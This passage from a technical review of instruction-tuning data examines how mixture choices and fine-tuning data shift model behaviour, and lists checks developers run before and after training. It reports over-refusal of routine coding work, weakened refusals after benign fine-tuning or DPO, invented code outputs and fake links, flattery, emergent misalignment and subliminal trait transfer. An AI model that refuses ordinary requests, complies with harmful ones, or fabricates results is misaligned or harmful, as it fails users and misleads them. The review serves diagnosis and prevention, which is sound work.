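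Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before training the mixtures that tested them. Across eight cases, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change. Mixtures chosen with the 32-billion-parameter model also beat equal shares in 11 of 12 cases on smaller Qwen models. Choosing a good mixture required only 24 trial runs, which took about 22 GPU-hours for the largest model. The improvement came with lower scores on other skills, which averaged 2.4 points below their scores with equal shares.

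Applying these particular effects to a general pool would be risky. The sources were narrow task types made from one small set of papers, and the pattern agreed only weakly with results from a second set, on cancer research. Scoring was also automatic, and an answer usually counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of GPT-5-mini's answer, so some gains may reflect matching wording or length. When only one-sentence answers were compared, the two largest gains remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

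Because the budget is fixed, dropping a harmful source also gives every remaining source more examples, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. In Tülu 3's removal runs, the remaining sources didn't gain examples, which may be one reason its skills appeared to interfere so little.

### Changing the shares during training

Some methods adjust a mixture automatically while the model trains. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMIXSFT*, treat each dataset as a slot machine with an unknown payoff, a standard setup known as a multi-armed bandit. Every 50 steps, the method tries one training step on a small batch from each dataset and measures how much the loss falls as a proportion of its starting value. It keeps a running average of these results, Q, and draws from dataset k with probability

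$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_k}\, p_k^{(0)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}\, p_j^{(0)}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here p⁽⁰⁾ is a dataset's original share, K is the number of datasets, β controls how strongly the method favors high payoffs, and γ keeps every dataset's share above zero. Suppose a dataset starts with 10% of a 19-dataset mixture and has a payoff of 0.8, and the others each have a payoff of 0.4. With the paper's settings for its larger model (β = 5 and γ = 0.3), the dataset's share rises to about 33%.

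Shin and colleagues compared this with sampling each dataset in proportion to its size and with sampling all datasets equally. The table shows averages over ten tests.

| Model and mixture | Equal shares | Proportional | DynamixSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tülu 2 | 24.84 | 26.67 | 27.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tülu 3 | 28.67 | 31.42 | 33.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 2 | 46.68 | 50.00 | 52.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 | 56.72 | 61.55 | 63.11 |

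Giving each dataset an equal share did worst every time because it repeats the examples in small datasets too often. Tülu 3 includes a set of 24 different handwritten examples, and with equal shares the model would see each of them about 2,000 times in a single pass.

The gains over proportional sampling look solid for the 1B model, at 1.0 and 1.7 points, with standard deviations below 0.25 over three runs. The 8B results are less certain because Shin and colleagues appear to have copied the scores for their two proportional baselines instead of training new models. All ten scores in each baseline are identical to those that Lambert and colleagues published for their Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 models. Shin and colleagues also used a learning rate twice as high as Tülu 3's, so some of the 8B gain could come from that or from other differences in training.

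The method also depends on the proportions that people chose first, so it is better described as a way to adjust a sensible mixture than to find one. When the researchers removed those proportions from the formula, the 1B model's average on Tülu 2 fell from 27.7 to 25.9, lower than with ordinary proportional sampling.

Shin and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 12.7%, much less than for three earlier methods. Their calculation assumes that checking a dataset takes only a forward pass, about a third of the computation in a training step. The trial step they describe would also need a backward pass, and counting the whole check would bring the extra computation to roughly 50%.

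### A study that found little effect

Mixing ratios don't always seem to matter. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, combined Tülu 3 with a dataset of moral judgments in different proportions and trained Qwen3-1.7B on each version. The base model averaged 68.5 on ten general tests. Every resulting model averaged between 70.8 and 71.2, including one trained only on the moral data.

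Zeng and Mai conclude that, for a model this small, learning to follow instructions matters much more than which instructions it sees. If they are right, the results of the other studies in this section, most of which used larger models, may not apply to models this small. Zeng and Mai ran each version only once, but the averages were nearly identical across so many ratios that chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect on these tests.

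The choice of tests is a better reason for doubt, because all ten cover knowledge, science questions, reading or common sense, and none covers math, code or following exact instructions. The model trained only on moral data also couldn't produce answers in the format required by a separate test of values, which the averages don't include. Every model trained on some Tülu 3 data could, and the ratio again made little difference among them, with scores between 0.838 and 0.852.

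Tülu 3's ablations show the same contrast within one set of models. MMLU stayed between 61.0 and 62.4 whichever part of the data Lambert and colleagues removed, but removing the relevant data lowered scores by 12 points on GSM8K, 18 on safety and 19 on IFEval. If they had measured only MMLU, they too would have found that the mixture hardly mattered.

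## Checking what else the model learned: refusals, errors, tone and traits

A model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests can stay level while training changes how often it refuses requests, invents facts or flatters its user. Developers usually notice these changes only if they test for them. Because a few projects have published all their training data, researchers have traced some of the changes to particular examples.

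### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Many developers start from a model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further on a public pool. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested how this affects refusals. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, sent the models harmful requests, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

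| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting rates differ slightly within each model because the researchers used each dataset's own system message. With Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but extra passes through the data didn't always weaken them further. Refusals also weakened more in some categories, including malware and fraud, so an average over all categories can hide a serious gap in one.

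A likely cause is that almost every response in these pools does what the user asked. Training on them makes helpful replies more probable, and few examples teach the model to refuse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that after training on harmless data, models that take audio input could still detect harmful requests but refused them less often. Attacks on one model succeeded less than 10% of the time before training and up to 87% of the time afterward. The 87% figure came from training data selected for its similarity to harmful material, so ordinary data would probably do less damage.

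Other studies confirm that some harmless examples do far more damage than others. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) selected examples whose internal representations or gradients resembled those of harmful data, and training on them weakened refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and adds that toxicity filters can't catch them because the text isn't toxic.

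*DataShield* (2026), a filter designed for this problem, scores each example by how far it shifts the model's internal representations toward compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples complied with harmful requests more often, while the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples helped preserve refusals. These tests used only the two extremes of each dataset, so removing the highest-scoring examples from a large pool might help less.

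### Safety examples and over-refusal

The 2023 study also tried adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca data. Adding 500 of these safety examples lowered GPT-3.5's rate of highly harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%. Doubling the number to 1,000 brought no further gain, with a rate of 22.1%. Both rates were still far above the original 5.5%. The researchers suggest that the original refusals came from training on human feedback, which a few refusals in an instruction-tuning set may not fully replace.

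Tülu 3's much larger safety set had a stronger effect. Removing it lowered the model's safety score by 18 points. But Tülu 3 was trained from a base model, so it had no earlier refusals to preserve. The two results therefore don't show how many safety examples a developer should add when training a finished assistant.

Models can also be too cautious and refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help write a routine PHP function for buying vouchers and warned about unauthorized access to financial data, apparently because the function names included words such as "invoice" and "voucher". A safety dataset made up only of harmful requests could teach this mistake, because it contains no harmless requests that use the same words.

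Adding such examples can fix over-refusal but may also weaken refusals the developer wants to keep. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examined when training models to answer harmless requests they had initially refused makes them more willing to answer harmful ones. Developers need to test both kinds of request after such a change. XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound unsafe, is a common test for over-refusal.

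### Tracing weaker refusals to preference data

After instruction tuning, many assistants go through direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The prompts often come from the same pools used for instruction tuning. According to *Alignment Pretraining*, WildChat supplied 30,248 of the roughly 150,000 pairs in the preference data for Olmo 3's ordinary assistant.

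Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found that DPO on Dolci, the Olmo 3 data, made four Llama and Olmo models of 7 to 70 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the data seems to have made them more compliant in general.

In 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a similar change in an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a paper from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. After DPO, the model complied with one kind of harmful request it had previously refused. To find out why, Xiao and Aranguri used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

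Researchers collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterward. For each request, they subtracted the average activations of the old response from those of the new one, then averaged the results into a single direction. They calculated a similar difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs. The pairs whose differences pointed in the same direction were the most likely causes of the change in behavior.

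They then changed the data and repeated the DPO training. The next table shows the effect on 120 test prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat logs that Zheng and colleagues collected.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses | Effect on other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No harm to math, instruction following or over-refusal |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small drop in math |
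| Remove data from four of the 20 models that generated responses | 84% | No drop in math |

In many top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Some of these labels were probably mistakes, which would explain why swapping the labels worked better than deleting the pairs. The lowest-ranked pairs contained the opposite error, such as a chosen response that refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television program. The model was therefore learning from the same dataset to be too permissive with some requests and too cautious with others.

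This is strong evidence because Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model instead of relying on the ranking. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a version of LESS, the gradient method for data selection, and $500 for an LLM judge. However, those two methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. The main test removed 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data.

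A ranking of examples would have been weak evidence on its own. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that some example will always rank highest for any behavior, whether or not it matters much. A ranking also doesn't explain why examples that taught the opposite behavior didn't prevent the change.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict such changes before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one concept, and looked for features more active in Dolci's chosen responses than in its rejected ones. Across the whole dataset, these differences in activity explained about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed in the trained model's responses. For changes limited to particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%.

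Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the data made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a pattern nobody would have thought to test for. Bhalla and colleagues deleted matching pairs to try to prevent a tendency toward questionable fan fiction, but the model still learned some of it. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the earlier instruction-tuning data. Removing examples from one training stage may do little if the model has already learned the behavior in another.

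They had more success with refusals by changing the reward, the score that DPO implicitly gives each response:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here, r is the original reward for response y to prompt x, s measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted behavior, and λ controls the size of the correction. The correction keeps the model from being rewarded for that behavior, and reversing its sign strengthens a behavior instead. This was the only method tested that fairly consistently made the model refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones.

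### False claims

Training on facts that the base model hasn't learned could make it more likely to generate made-up answers. Suppose a response gives the birth year of an obscure poet, and the base model never learned that year. Training still makes that answer more probable. The model may memorize the year, but it may also learn to give a confident date whenever someone asks about a little-known person. A larger share of such examples gives the model more training in stating facts it hasn't learned.

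The imitation experiments from 2023 fit this explanation, since LLaMA's score on factual questions fell after it trained on ChatGPT's conversations. But those conversations also changed the style and length of its answers, so unfamiliar facts may not be the cause. A fairer test would keep the number and format of examples the same and vary only the share of facts that the base model can't recall. To estimate that share, a developer can ask the base model each question several times and count the questions it never gets right.

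The evidence is much better for false claims that come from accidental patterns in the data. Murray and colleagues traced several of these in Tülu 3. Its training data includes about 11,000 prompts from the CoCoNot dataset, which trains the model to correct users' false assumptions. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. The trained model also "corrected" true assumptions, such as by replying that Benjamin Franklin didn't invent the lightning rod when asked when he had invented it.

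In further training runs with different numbers of these examples, either removing the false-invention questions or adding similar questions about true inventions made the model reject fewer true facts. Removing the rest of CoCoNot also reduced these errors, so the specific questions and the general habit of disagreeing both contributed. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so adding true examples seems a better remedy than no longer teaching the model to disagree.

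Commercial models make similar errors. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Its training data isn't public, so the cause is unknown.

Tülu 3 also learned to invent the results of running code. About 65% of the responses in NuminaMath-TIR, one of its math sources, use the Python library SymPy to solve the problem. Tülu 3 can't run Python while it answers, so it sometimes made up the output. Murray and colleagues suspected that LaTeX, a notation for typesetting math, triggered this behavior. LaTeX appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but only 0.07% of those in the other math sets. When they added LaTeX to test questions without changing the meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The problem persisted after reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers.

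Fake links are another kind of false claim. After DPO on Dolci, Llama-3.1-8B added more web links to its answers on sensitive subjects. Bhalla and colleagues checked these links by hand and found that almost all were invented. They also tested for three other unwanted behaviors, including flattering users who asked about speculative physics. Their corrections reduced all four behaviors on average, but only the reduction in fake links was statistically significant.

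### Style, length and identity

A model copies much of its teacher's formatting, as the counts of bold text and headings in the WildChat-50M experiments showed. It can also learn to choose a format based on irrelevant details of the prompt. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in one coding dataset. The trained model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code.

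The layout of a prompt had a larger effect. Some of Tülu 3's data trains the model to extract information from a passage and answer with a single "yes" or "no". Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 reasoning questions the same layout, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on this mixture, hardly changed. Tülu 3's reasoning ability was the same in both cases, so a benchmark score can depend partly on whether the benchmark's prompt layout resembles something in the training data.

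A small share of the training data can change a model's tone. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of Dolci's prompts to add a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or a habit of mentioning goblins. The model trained on the goblin version mentioned goblins in half of its responses to benchmark questions. These changes were deliberate and consistent, so a mild tendency in 5% of an ordinary dataset would probably have less effect.

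When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce only one of bold text, emojis, tables, dividing lines or em dashes, the others usually declined too. The two methods that worked best overall were the reward correction and leaving the relevant tokens out of training. A developer who wants fewer emojis but still needs tables should check both afterward.

A model trained on long responses also tends to write long answers, which can bias an LLM judge. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a pool that only made answers longer would appear to win by 60% to 40%. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length but not for other features that judges may favor, such as headings and lists. Comparing answers of similar length, and reporting average lengths alongside win rates, makes length bias easier to see.

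Models also learn how to identify themselves from the responses. If a pool contains ChatGPT's answers to questions about itself, the trained model may say that it is ChatGPT. Deleting self-descriptions, as Teknium did with some in OpenHermes, does not teach the model the correct answer.

Tülu 3's developers used a small set of prompts to teach the model that the Allen Institute for AI had made it. Murray and colleagues put the number at 220 of about 940,000. The model learned this, but it sometimes said the institute had made other companies' models too. As with the inventions, the developers could add contrasting examples, such as questions about who made Claude or Llama.

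### Persona vectors

Keyword searches won't find every example that makes a model more flattering or hostile. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and other researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations. They tested the method on real chat data, including LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait and can flag examples an LLM-based content filter would miss.

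To score a training example for flattery, the developer follows these steps.

1. Have the model write some flattering responses and some neutral ones. Average the activations for each group at one layer, then subtract the neutral average from the flattering one. The result is the persona vector, v.
2. Run the example's prompt x and response y through the model before training, and record the activations a(x, y).
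3. Have the same model write its own response y′ to the prompt, and record a(x, y′).
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and measure how far the difference points along v.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for this score, which is called the projection difference:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let v be (0.6, 0.8), the activations for the dataset's response be (2, 3) and those for the model's own response be (1, 1). The difference is (1, 2), so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If the activations for the model's own response were already (2, 2.5), the score would be only 0.4. The dataset's response is equally flattering in both cases, but the model has much less to learn from it in the second.

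The score is a simplified version of an influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal and colleagues show that removing the most compute-intensive parts of that calculation leaves a measure of how strongly the example pushes the activations along v. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. A simpler version that skips the model's own response and uses only v · a(x, y) took 57 seconds.

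To test these scores, Kowal and colleagues mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as dangerous medical advice. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced this effect. The methods that need little compute did well when the bad examples resembled the trait being measured, but were much less reliable when the bad examples were math mistakes and the trait was "evil." A low score therefore doesn't prove that an example is safe.

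They also tried the methods on real data from OpenAssistant, using the Qwen2-7B base model. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for evil behavior from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simplest method rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same conversation score of 67.

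This result is promising, but all the evil scores were very low to begin with. Training on less data could also have kept the score down, so a random 5% of the conversations would be the right comparison.

### The WildChat-tuned Olmo models

In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Xiaoqing Sun, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels used similar measurements to study how training changes the values a model prioritizes in its answers. They gave 43,960 questions to Olmo 3 7B. Each question set two values against each other, such as personal freedom and caution, and a language model judged which one Olmo's answer favored. The researchers used these judgments to rank 265 values at each stage of training.

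In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values rose during instruction tuning and fell during DPO. They then tried to predict the changes from the preference data alone. For each value, they calculated how much further the chosen responses pointed along its direction than the rejected ones did, and averaged the difference over the dataset. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

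The correlation makes the method look more precise than it is. Many of the values rise or fall together depending on how often a model refuses, and Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from Olmo refusing less. The method may therefore have detected that single shift rather than 265 separate ones. A developer could still use it to predict that refusals are likely to weaken. Using a random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions.

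The project also trained several versions of Olmo further on WildChat. According to the *Olmo-WildChat* model card on Hugging Face, the main version used 10,000 examples. Four others used half of these, chosen by how strongly each example pointed toward one of two values, "balanced and measured approaches" or "individuality and personalization."

Training on the safer half of WildChat made Olmo favor safety more than training on all 10,000 examples did, apparently because the other half pushed the model in the opposite direction. A pool can therefore seem to have little effect on a trait because its examples cancel out, and a developer who later filters it for an unrelated reason could shift the trait.

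In Tülu 3's ablation, removing WildChat raised the safety score by 2 points. This does not necessarily contradict the WildChat result here, because Tülu 3 used safety benchmarks, while this project measured a broader set of values in a model that had already completed instruction tuning. Neither result shows that WildChat is safe or unsafe for every model.

Training Olmo with DPO on a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness made it less safe. The method had predicted the opposite because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The prediction had not compared the chosen responses with what Olmo would have written itself, which was much safer.

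### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and other researchers described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiment. In one example, the researchers told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained a student on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

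The teacher and student generally have to share a base model. A likely reason is that the numbers contain faint patterns produced by the teacher's particular weights. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to imitate those patterns, it also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. In a student with different starting weights, those patterns would have no connection to the trait.

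Teachers and students often share a base model in practice. In the teacher comparisons, some base models learned best from their own instruction-tuned versions. A developer who chooses such a teacher because it gives better scores could also pass on traits that no text filter would find.

The risk may depend on how the developer trains the student. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If so, developers who update all the weights have less reason to worry. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in other experiments it appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The LoRA explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

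Testing the teacher for unwanted traits before generating data is sensible in either case. If it has any, the developer can switch to a teacher with a different base model.

### Checks before and after training

Before training, a developer can look for likely problems in the pool and record how the starting model behaves.

- Run all the behavior tests on the starting model, with the same system message and settings that the finished model will use.
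- Search the responses for the names of AI companies and models. Read a sample before deleting any, since some will be honest statements about what a model can't do.
- Count the refusals, and check that the pool also contains harmless requests that use similar words and get a helpful answer.
- Compare prompt wording, layout and response length across sources. A feature that appears almost entirely in one source, as LaTeX did in NuminaMath, may become a trigger.
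- Find responses that claim to have run code, searched the web or opened a file. Remove or rewrite them if the finished model won't have those tools.
- Score a random 1% of the pool for any trait that would be a serious problem, then read the highest-scoring examples.

After training, the same tests will show what changed. Some problems need tests of their own.

- Test harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar, and report the results for each category of harm separately.
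- Ask about true and false claims in exactly the same wording, and count how often the model rejects the true ones.
- Ask who made the model, then ask who made several others.
- Change the layout of some benchmark questions without changing their meaning. A large drop in the score suggests that the model is reacting to the format.
- Ask for links and references, and check that they exist.
- Report answer length and formatting alongside any score from an LLM judge.
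- If an unwanted behavior appears, remove the suspected examples, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number at random.
- Repeat the tests after DPO or reinforcement learning, because later stages can weaken refusals that instruction tuning taught.
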